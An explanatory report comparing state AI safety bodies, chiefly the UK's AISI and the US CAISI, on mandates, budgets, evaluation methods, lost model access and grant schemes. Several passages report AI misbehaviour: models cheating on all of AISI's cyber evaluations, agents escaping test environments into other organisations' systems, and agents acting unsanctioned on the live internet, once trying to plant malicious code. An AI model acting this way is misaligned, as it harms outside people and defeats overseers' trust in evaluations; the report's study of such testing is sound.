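# Institutional models for state AI safety bodies: evaluator, regulator, laboratory or standards body

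## What a state AI safety body is and what its founders must decide

A state AI safety body is a government-backed organisation whose main task is the safety or security of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Most such bodies date from 2023 or later. The term covers institutes, offices and centres, whatever their legal powers. The UK's body tests AI systems by agreement with the companies that build them, while the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, can enforce a law against those companies.

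Much of the work concerns frontier models. A model is the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot, and a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) takes its idea of the frontier from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a summit in England in November 2023. The declaration covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with narrower systems that could do harm. Models drop off this frontier as better ones appear, so a body with a frontier mandate always has new models to work on. The UK's AI safety body had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by the time DSIT, the science and technology ministry that then housed it, published its accounts for 2025 to 2026.

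An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In 2024 the UK's evaluators tested whether a model could help with cyber-attacks, whether it had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that someone could misuse, whether it could act on its own in ways that people would struggle to control, and whether users could get round its safeguards. When an outside body runs such tests before the developer releases the model, this is called pre-deployment testing. It usually depends on voluntary access, which the developer grants by agreement and may withdraw.

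A standard is an agreed, published specification of how to measure or do something. It binds a company only if a law or contract makes it binding. A regulator is a body that can legally require companies to act in certain ways and penalise them if they don't. People sometimes confuse the two, understandably, because a standard can become part of a regulatory process. Araujo and colleagues say this is the case in the EU, whereas in Japan and the US the work on standards was a light-touch development of procedures.

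The model originated in the UK. In April 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. It renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, then turned it into the AI Safety Institute, announced in November, the month of the Bletchley summit. The US announced its own AI Safety Institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024.

Both original institutes have since changed their names. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that the UK institute would become the AI Security Institute. Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute* linked the new name to a focus on serious risks with security implications. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).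 Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* described a similar shift in its purpose, toward US competitiveness and foreign threats.

A third American name came in autumn 2026: the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The likely cause is an executive order of late September, in which President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they had written "Artificial Intelligence", as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* recounted. The order gives the new term the existing statutory definition of AI, according to the wording in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, so the change does not by itself widen what the center covers. From here on, CAISI means the US body and AISI the UK body, whatever the date. (Many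 writers use "AISI" for any country's institute.)

### The first wave, two years on

Araujo and colleagues grouped the UK, US and Japanese institutes of 2023 and 2024 as a "first wave" with three common features: they were technical bodies inside government, they had a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI but no general responsibility for AI policy, and they had no regulatory powers. Their work covered research, standards and cooperation, and evaluations were central to all three. Research produces the tests, standards can include them as benchmarks, and shared tests give governments something specific to cooperate on.

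The paper also offers reasons why this design worked. It suggests that a government body probably found it easier to get access to unreleased models, because a company that refused might face stricter rules later. Such a body could also draw on sensitive information from other agencies. Staying small and out of regulation spared the institutes procedure and political trouble. These claims are plausible, but the evidence was thin in October 2024, when the oldest institute was less than a year old and only the UK had published significant work on actual evaluations. The paper calls its own account a simplified snapshot.

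AISI and CAISI still lack regulatory power. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, notes that neither can compel a company to do anything. The US Commerce Department recently put export controls on Mythos and Fable, two models by the US developer Anthropic. CAISI is part of that department and had apparently tested one of the models days before it went offline, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision.

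The institutes are also still technical and governmental. AI Security Institute pages from June 2026 put the UK body's technical staff at more than 100, and Transformer credits CAISI with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The institutes have been much less successful at staying free from politics, at least in the US. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into his tenure. His successor resigned within months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, cites two anonymous former officials as saying that officials had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

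The safety mandate has changed more than any other feature, and differently in the two countries. DSIT's *Performance report* attributed the UK institute's new name to a focus on national security risks. Yet its research still covers alignment (whether AI systems behave as their makers intend), influence on people's views, and the resilience of society, so its work has narrowed less than its name. In the US, the purpose itself changed. In March, NIST (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology, presented five focus areas for CAISI. Three concerned the spread of American AI and competition with China, and two concerned security. The center's current mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still includes evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, which keeps it within the definition of a state AI safety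 body. It also includes guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, which is far from the shared safety agenda of 2023.

Research has become the function on which the two bodies differ most. AISI publishes its findings. Transformer reports that the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing model assessments in June 2026, and by August Congress was asking about the lack of publications. The halt may not be total, since NIST's page for the center lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released on 16 June. On standards the two bodies have, if anything, moved closer. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) sets out October 2026 budget plans for AISI to develop technical standards as well as carrying out tests.

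A founder who copies "the AISI model" in late 2026 has to specify which institute and which year. The UK and US bodies each still have a technical team inside government that tests powerful models and cannot compel anyone.

### Four decisions

The first-wave label bundles together things that a government can decide separately. There are four of them.

Founders must decide whether the body will mainly test models, do or fund research, write standards, or enforce rules. Few bodies have the people to do all of these well. Japan announced that its institute would do no research and development itself, and planned to use evaluations and research from partner institutes abroad. The UK's AISI tests models itself and also has more than £15 million to fund outside researchers.

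Founders must also decide whether the body that tests AI systems should enforce rules. A tester without powers depends on companies' goodwill or their fear of something worse. A tester with powers can require cooperation, but companies may then share less with it than the law requires. The Centre for Future Generations' 2024 comparison, *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, raised that worry about the EU AI Office, the only body in its sample with regulatory powers.

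A government must also decide how wide the body's mandate is, meaning which risks and tasks it covers. A narrow mandate covers the worst things that frontier models could help bring about. Wider mandates add harms such as bias and fraud, or the promotion of AI in the economy. Araujo and colleagues defended a narrow mandate, arguing that sectoral agencies can handle AI in their own fields, whereas nobody else was keeping up with the frontier. They also recorded the complaint that this focus neglects both fairness and competitiveness.

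The last decision is which ministry, agency or institution will host the body. The host shapes the budget, the hiring and who hears the findings first, and it can change suddenly. AISI belonged to DSIT until July 2026, when the Prime Minister broke up that ministry and moved the institute to the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

These decisions constrain one another. The EU AI Office has enforcement powers because it exists to apply the AI Act, which covers the whole EU market for AI. Those powers came with a wide mandate and a place within the European Commission. A government that wants enforcement powers without such a wide mandate would need a narrower law, and one without any AI law currently has no enforcement powers to assign.

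### Ten bodies compared

The 2024 entries below draw on Araujo and colleagues and on the Centre for Future Generations. By then, Australia and South Korea had joined the international network of institutes but had announced little about their own. Iyer (2024) noted in *From Safety to Innovation* that October that India had announced public consultations on an institute. The rows for these three countries give only these early steps, and a dash marks an open cell.

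| Body | Host | Leading function | Mandate | Legal powers | Latest budget and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | Cabinet Office (move from DSIT announced July 2026) | Testing and research | Serious risks from advanced AI, with a focus on security | None | £66m per financial year and 100+ technical staff (June 2026); additional £120m (October 2026) |
| US: CAISI | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Testing, with work on voluntary standards | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; foreign AI systems; US competitiveness | None | $10m a year (November 2026), or about $15m with a federal loan (July 2026); less than a third of AISI's staff (July 2026) |
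| EU: AI Office | European Commission, directorate for communications and technology | Regulation | The AI Act, including systemic risk from general-purpose models | Enforces the AI Act | €46.5m to set up (2024) |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | Evaluation methods and standards | Safety of advanced AI | None (2024) | Unclear in 2024 |
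| Canada: AI Safety Institute | – | Evaluations (2024) | – | – | C$50m for 2024 to 2029 |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | Infocomm Media Development Authority | Research | Testing, safe design of models, origin of AI-made content | None (2024) | S$50m to set up (2022) |
| France: AI Evaluation Center | Inria (computer science) and LNE (measurement), two national institutes | Evaluation and research | Innovation alongside safety | None (2024) | Unclear in 2024 |
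| South Korea: in the network (2024) | – | – | – | – | – |
| India: consulting on an institute (October 2024) | – | – | – | – | – |
| Australia: in the network (2024) | – | – | – | – | – |

The amounts in the budget column are not directly comparable. The EU and Singaporean sums paid for setting up, while Canada's covers five years, or about C$10 million a year. The published figures for AISI also look inconsistent because they cover different periods. Araujo and colleagues listed £100 million "until 2030", while Centre for Future Generations described more than £100 million at the start, plus a promise to hold yearly funding at its 2024/25 level until 2030. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece of September 2026, gives £240 million from the government in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million. The first sum is more than three times the second, so it is presumably a settlement for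 several years.

Published comparisons of UK and US funding disagree for a similar reason. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News put CAISI's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Four months earlier, Transformer reported that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding ratios differ mostly because the two outlets counted CAISI's funding differently. The Associated Press counted only the yearly allocation. Transformer counted about $15 million, because it added half of a $10 million loan that CAISI is to receive over two years from the federal Technology Modernization Fund.

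Neither article gives its full arithmetic, but it is easy to reconstruct. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million in October 2026. At that rate, AISI's £66 million is about $89 million, which is 8.9 times $10 million and 5.9 times $15 million. The second ratio matches "almost six". "One-eighth" slightly overstates the US share, perhaps because of rounding or an older exchange rate. The $10 million figure is the better guide to what CAISI can count on each year, and the $15 million figure is the better guide to what it can spend now.

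Both ratios may soon be out of date. The Treasury has not said over what period AISI will receive its additional £120 million. If the money is spread over three years, AISI's budget would rise to about £106 million a year, about 14 times CAISI's regular allocation. In Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most that the House's spending ceiling allowed when a committee took up the bill in June 2026. A discussion draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, slightly more than AISI's present annual budget.

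## Testing models inside government

In the evaluator model, the state employs staff who write tests for AI systems, run them and interpret the results. AISI is the fullest example, and CAISI does the same kind of work.

Governments have cheaper ways to learn about a model than testing it themselves. They can commission tests from a university or company, or review the tests a developer has run on its own model. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides every audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. State evaluators do all three. A government that commissions tests leaves evidence collection, and often the method, to someone else. A government that reviews a developer's tests does only the judging, based on evidence the company chose to collect.

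A body can fill more than one of these roles. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a study on cyber tasks that the institute ran with an outside firm, Irregular. A body can be called an evaluator when its own staff can run a demanding test from beginning to end.

### From access agreement to publication

An evaluation of an unreleased model starts with an agreement, because the model sits on the developer's computers and outsiders need permission to run it. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before and after public release, do research with the companies, and run tests in classified environments. According to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026), the agreements build on earlier partnerships, which the parties renegotiated to match the Commerce Secretary's directives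 and the White House's AI Action Plan. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It did not say how many took place before release, so the total measures its activity more than its early access.

Test results depend on which version of the model the testers get. The public version of a frontier model usually has safeguards, such as classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous requests) and training to refuse those requests. Testers who use only that version learn whether the safeguards hold, but much less about what the model could do for someone who got past them. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. AISI can also switch off developers' cyber classifiers because the developers treat it as a trusted testing partner, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI tests the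 strength of safeguards separately.

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes how to design a test. Testers begin with a risk model, an account of how somebody could turn a capability into harm, and choose tasks that match its steps. If the worry is an inexperienced criminal, the prompts should read as an inexperienced person would write them. Testers can't let a model cause the actual harm, so they often use a harmless substitute task and check with specialists that it is a good proxy for the dangerous one.

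Time limits how much of this they can do before a release. AISI's 2024 plan had tiers:

- Light, automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.
- If those tests turn up a worrying jump in ability, testers spend one to two weeks on manual work, including some probing by experts.
- The most serious cases get several weeks. Experts attack the model at length, and testers may run an uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

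AISI described the tiers as its ideal end state, so the timings are better read as a plan than as a record of what happens.

The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) cyber tests are an example of a finished design. The simpler ones are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find hidden data by exploiting a weakness in a target system. Each challenge tests a narrow skill, but a real attack combines many, so AISI also built simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. The first, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, a human would need about 20 hours to complete it.

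A model's score also depends on how hard the testers try to get its best performance, which evaluators call elicitation. They can vary the prompts, train the model further on similar tasks, or wrap it in software that gives it tools and repeated attempts. They have to keep the practice tasks separate from the scored ones, or the score will overstate the model's ability. Scores on the ranges depend heavily on the token budget, which caps how many tokens, or fragments of text, a model may read and write in each attempt. AISI allowed 100 million per attempt, or up to a billion for ten attempts by one model on one range. Results were still improving at the cap, so the scores are closer to a lower bound than an upper bound on what the model can do.

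These scores mean little without a baseline. The AI Security Institute (AISI) timed human experts on over a third of the tasks in its narrower cyber suite, and experts estimated the time for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) uses these times to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in expert time, that it completes with a given reliability. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded that trend.

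The range results changed just as quickly. Cooling Tower, in the last column, is AISI's other range. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

| Model | The Last Ones, full completions | Average steps out of 32 | Cooling Tower, full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | None |
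| Claude Mythos Preview, version tested in April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 | None |
| GPT-5.5, reported in May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, reported in May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – | 3 of 10 |

With only ten attempts, chance could easily produce the gap between three successes and six. A standard 95% confidence interval for three in ten is about 7% to 65%. The better evidence of progress is that no earlier model had finished either range. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, and before April 2025 no model could complete any task at that level.

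The ranges are also easier than real targets. They have no active defenders, often lack ordinary defensive software, and don't penalise a model for setting off alarms. The attacker also starts with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded only that the April version could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, and AISI could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones.

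After the tests, the developer receives the results. If testers have found a way around a safeguard, the company can repair it before release but is not obliged to, and CAISI calls such repairs voluntary product improvements. In a 2024 account, AISI described the evaluator as a constructive partner to developers and said the science was too new for an evaluation to certify that a system is safe. The developer therefore receives a list of findings rather than a pass or fail.

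The results also go to the rest of government. AISI tracks models' cyber abilities partly so that ministers and agencies can prepare, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which writes security advice for British organisations. In the US, the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, gives CAISI regular feedback, and evaluators from elsewhere in government may join the tests.

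Publication is the last step and is optional. AISI published its first Mythos Preview results in the month Anthropic announced the model. Publishing everything would be unwise because, as Stein and colleagues point out, adversarial test results can show people how to misuse a model, and test material can leak into the training data for later models. Publication also depends on political permission, which CAISI has lacked since June 2026.

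### Why the state might do this itself

The argument for state testers begins with developers' incentives. A company that finds its model dangerous faces delay, expense and perhaps new rules, so it has reasons to test less thoroughly or understate what it finds. An outside auditor that the company picks and pays has a reason to be lenient, because a lenient auditor is more likely to get the next contract. Stein and colleagues cite research showing that private financial auditors with conflicts of interest did poorer work.

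The record is more mixed than this claim about incentives suggests. Developers sometimes publish bad news about themselves. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic admitted that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. The incentive argument also calls only for testers who are independent of the developer, which could include a private firm appointed by the state. Stein and colleagues rate such firms as potentially highly independent, but warn that many currently have conflicts of interest because they also sell consulting.

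Secrecy is a stronger reason to use government staff, but it applies to fewer tests. *Early lessons* explains that detailed risk modelling often needs highly sensitive information about routes to harm and the people who might take them. A tester who doesn't know which obstacles stop real attackers can't tell which of a model's answers matter. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, goes further, saying that only authorised government bodies may be able to carry out some national security evaluations. The strength of the argument depends on how much testing needs secret information. Outside experts can get security clearance, and AISI has described its cyber ranges in a public paper. The argument is probably strongest for tests involving chemical and biological weapons, and for those that draw on intelligence about particular groups.

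The remaining premise is that a state that can't test models can't judge anyone else's tests. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* based the whole project on a version of this, arguing that governments need to understand the technology better before they can regulate it well. AISI's own work is good evidence for it. Its testers found that raising the cap on computing changes how capable a model looks and how fast the field seems to be moving. In July 2026 they reported that models had cheated in every one of their cyber capability evaluations. Officials who had only read company reports might not know to ask about the token budget, the model version, or whether anyone had checked how the model got its answers.

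The state may not have to run every test itself. American regulators, for example, leave the testing of radio devices to private auditors, whom they supervise. Stein and colleagues examined whether AI could work this way by comparing nine audit regimes, mostly American, in fields such as aviation, nuclear cybersecurity, company accounts and medical software.

The researchers scored each field on "criticality", which combines the uncertainty of the risks, the possible harm to outsiders, the cost of checking a company's claims, and the sensitivity of the information involved. Public bodies did more of the auditing in fields with high criticality and in fields where a few companies dominated the market. From this the researchers derived a procedure in which a government first assesses how critical an audit is, then chooses the auditor that has, or could efficiently build, the staff, skill and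 access it requires. Where risks are well understood and the audit procedure is standard, even an auditor chosen by the company may be enough.

Applied to AI, the procedure divides the work between public bodies and private firms. Public bodies should be directly involved in tests of critical risks, such as those to national security, particularly when testers need sensitive information or deep access. Deep access means studying a model's internal workings (white-box testing) or having a level of access between that and ordinary use (gray-box testing). Private firms under public oversight could audit a company's management and security and run black-box tests, in which the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. AISI's ranges would fall on the public side because they use extra software and concern national security. Routine multiple-choice tests would not need civil servants to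 run them.

The study acknowledges its limits. It covers nine cases and describes how regimes divide the work, but doesn't measure which of them are effective. Concluding that AI should follow the practice of other dangerous industries assumes that regimes tend to fit their conditions. History and politics also shape regimes, and a few of the nine could be bad arrangements that lasted. The study is still useful to someone founding a state AI safety body, because it moves the question from whether the state should test to which tests it should keep for itself.

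### Cost, staff and immature methods

Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that public bodies in large jurisdictions such as the EU or the US may need hundreds of employees for this work. AISI is close to that number. CAISI is far below it, even though it serves the US, where most of the leading developers are.

Building tests accounts for much of the expense. In a review of its first year, AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, estimated that its evaluation suites had taken thousands of hours of work. The suites also become outdated as models improve. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of the longest tasks in the narrow cyber suite every time, even on a restricted budget. AISI was planning ranges with active defences because undefended ones would soon fail to distinguish between the best models. A government that tests models itself therefore has to pay for new tests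 with each generation of AI.

The cost is held down partly because few companies can afford to train frontier models, so there are few to test. AISI has also released much of its software for anyone to use, including Inspect, its framework for running evaluations, and a newer tool that stops a test once further runs would add little. Stein and colleagues suggest having the industry pay part of the cost. But the number of tests per model may grow. In 2024 AISI hoped eventually to test systems at several points in their lives, including after major updates. A later version of Mythos Preview finished a range that the earlier version could not, which shows why repeated testing is useful.

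Recruitment may limit public bodies more than money does, because they compete for the same engineers as very rich companies. AISI opened an office in San Francisco partly to be near them. *AI Safety Institutes* warned in 2024 that many countries lack the money and expertise to evaluate the latest systems, and suggested secondments and shared tools. Joint testing also helps. AISI and CAISI assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3 together in 2026, and AISI agreed in May to share evaluation practices and research findings with Australia's institute. A small country can join such work without a full testing team, but it then depends on its partners for most of the evidence.

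The objection that the methods are immature has become more serious since 2024, when it mostly meant that scores were hard to interpret. In July 2026, during a routine AISI cyber evaluation, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Nearly all of the actions came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

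The testers were partly responsible for this. They had allowed open internet access and switched off the developers' filters, both common choices in this kind of work. They had also misconfigured some tasks, so that the instructions wrongly implied there was no solution within the rules. The institute had no live monitoring of the runs and learned of the problem only when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. It has since set out plans for tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a proper solution. It also said it intended to have METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, review the incident independently. Such a review matters for the evaluator model because a state tester needs its work checked as much as a developer does.

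Private testers and AI companies use similarly immature methods and have had similar accidents, so these problems don't help a founder decide who should test. They are a reason not to treat a test result as proof of safety. Testing inside government also carries a risk that reviewing other people's tests does not, because a state body that runs powerful models without their filters can itself cause an incident.

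### Losing access in September 2026

Voluntary access was a weakness of the evaluator model from the start. Rowe (2024), in *MPs on AI*, reported that a committee of British MPs had found that the institute could not get some developers' models for testing before release. The committee wanted the government to name the developers who refused and publish their reasons.

Access to models had improved greatly by 2026, but then it stopped being only the companies' decision. In June, US export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 temporarily shut out foreign users. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only, and AISI did not get it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time the institute had missed out on testing an Anthropic model before release. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, confirmed in a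 letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received the model. Anthropic had told the institute that no organisation outside the US had it. De Zoete added that AISI still had early access to some of the most capable systems and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until US authorities had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reported that neither the companies nor the White House had immediately commented. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the story to Bloomberg. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*,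 the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

The official also said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with the British test of GPT-6 Astra, unless American testers had already finished with it. The extent of the loss is also uncertain. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two times within a month that Anthropic declined to submit a model, but Mint and Business Standard identify only Mythos 5.1.

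On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In the speech, which The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes at length, he described weeks of talks with the US government and the developers, some at a gathering the King hosted in Scotland and some at the United Nations. He spoke of "retaining" access, whereas Infosecurity Magazine wrote that testing had resumed after the Trump administration had blocked every testing body outside the US. That is a much broader claim than Politico's report of a request to two companies.

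Gemini 4 Argon was the only model Narayan named, and the reported request did not involve Google, so the announcement doesn't establish that AISI has the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan said he was confident about testing the latest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

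The episode weakens the argument by Araujo and colleagues that fear of stricter rules would keep companies cooperating, because a company can answer that its own government asked it to refuse. A British law that gave AISI a right of access, as EU law does for the AI Office, would bind the developers but not the White House, and could leave a company with contradictory instructions from two states. CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements, but these are much safer for a country that hosts the companies than for one that doesn't. The leading developers are American, and the reported policy gives US testers priority.

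A tester that loses early access can still examine closed models once they are on general sale, usually with their filters on, and download open-weight models, whose trained parameters the developers publish. AISI estimated in July 2026 that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. A body restricted to these sources would therefore see dangerous abilities several months after the developers did. Mythos 5.1 was neither open-weight nor on general sale, so AISI could not access it by either route.

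## Doing research and paying others to do it

Plenty of safety research can be done without access to unreleased models, and some of it is pure mathematics. A government that wants more of this research can hire scientists or pay scientists who work elsewhere. In a state laboratory, the government's own staff choose the questions, run the experiments and keep the expertise. A funder publishes a call for proposals and pays the universities, companies or non-profits it selects to do the work.

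People conflate doing research with paying others to do it, partly because institutes do too. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's home page, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, lists two ways the institute conducts research, one of which is paying outside experts.

One body may have both a laboratory and a team of testers. The testers find out what a particular model can do, while the laboratory's scientists study questions that also apply to later models, such as how to estimate the chance of a very rare failure.

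### Canada: a funder with a small laboratory

The Canadian government set aside C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute in its April 2024 budget and launched it that November. The federal industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, hosts it. According to the ministry's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for its minister, a dedicated office there handles policy and international work, while research runs in two streams through existing organisations.

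The first stream goes through CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a non-profit in Toronto. Researchers propose the projects. The ministry's agreement with CIFAR is worth C$27 million and runs from November 2024 to March 2029, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions*. The second stream belongs to the National Research Council, the federal government's research organisation, and follows the government's priorities. The council's president, Mitch Davies, promised in CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024) that it would lead research projects itself. By late 2025 this stream had 13 projects, on subjects such as deepfake detection, safe robots and the risks of autonomous agents.

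Canada has both a laboratory and a funder, CIFAR, whose agreement accounts for 54% of the original budget. The remaining C$23 million has to cover the council's projects, the ministry's office and all other expenses.

CIFAR chooses projects much as an academic research council does. Its *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) invited teams at Canadian universities, each led by a social scientist or humanities scholar, to apply for small grants. The program's research council and outside experts scored the proposals. Potential impact on society counted for 35% of the score, originality and significance for 25%, the applicants' research record and the feasibility of the plan for 15% each, and the mix of disciplines for 10%. Winners must report to CIFAR after the first year and again within 45 days of finishing.

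The awards so far have been small. In June 2025 CIFAR gave ten projects C$100,000 each for one year (Brooks 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). Two larger teams then received C$700,000 each, one to work on AI models' bias against dialects and the other on protecting courts from AI-generated content (Academica, *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*). Four alignment projects receive C$165,000 each for a year, with a possible second year (Brooks 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). One adapts statistical tools to failures so rare that ordinary testing would not show them. In March 2026 CIFAR awarded just over C$1 million in total to eight projects in the social sciences and humanities (Davidson 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*).

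Together these awards came to about C$4.1 million, or 15% of the agreement's value, when nearly a third of its term had passed. This assumes that the alignment money comes from the same agreement. CIFAR probably also spends some of the C$27 million on postdoctoral fellows and running costs, so the program is not as far behind as it looks from the awards alone.

The program's directors told Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, that they would start with known and emerging risks rather than the possibility that a far more intelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival. The 2026 alignment grants moved some of the money closer to the second concern.

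The institute's role has widened too. During 2025 it joined other countries' institutes in testing models, contributing tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, and signed a memorandum on research and testing with Cohere, a Canadian AI company. In June 2026 the government promised C$50 million to expand the institute. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists "transparent evaluations of AI models" among the intended uses of this money, alongside technical research and tracking new risks. The commitment does not specify whether civil servants, the National Research Council or outside researchers will run these evaluations.

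Canada still funds outsiders, and its largest commitment does not go through the institute. In September 2026 it joined Germany in promising up to C$300 million to LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer AI, as CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reported. That is six times the institute's original budget. The institute received another C$2 million in December for research on cyber defence, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

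### AISI as a laboratory

AISI does far more of its research in-house. *The Alignment Project*, a UK AI Security Institute page for grant applicants that is also a recruitment notice, describes a technical staff that includes senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford and has its own computing resources and priority access to the best models.

Some of their research comes directly out of testing. For example, testing showed that cyber scores rise with the token budget, which probably holds for other long tasks too. AISI's evaluation software is also a research output, and it outlasts the models it was first used on. Other research, including work by AISI's alignment team, starts from a question rather than a model.

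The main strength of this arrangement is that the scientists can move between questions without a new call for proposals and can test ideas on unreleased models. Their knowledge also remains available to ministers after a project ends, at least while the scientists stay. The main weakness is that they work for the government, which could stop them from publishing their findings, as the Trump administration stopped CAISI. A university researcher with a grant can usually publish without a minister's permission.

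Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* described AISI's additional £120 million as support for testing and research but did not give the split. The same October 2026 package includes £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in credits for using their models, up to twice the government's contribution to the lab. The lab would therefore rely on two companies for much of its equipment.

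### AISI's grant schemes

AISI is also a funder, and it has run three main schemes.

| Scheme | Opened | Money | Size of award | Applications | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | 2024 | £4m at first, planned to reach £8.5m | Up to £200,000 | 300+ | 20 |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5m | £50,000 to £200,000 | – | – |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £27m | £50,000 to £1m | 800+ | 60 |

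The Systemic Safety Grants fund research on AI in the places where people use it, such as hospitals, courts and power networks. The projects include one on AI in high-hazard industries, led partly by the Health and Safety Executive's science centre, and one on how organisations can investigate AI accidents and learn from them. *Strengthening AI resilience*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how the projects were selected. Two existing public funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran the process. More than 150 outside reviewers narrowed the applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI made the final choice.

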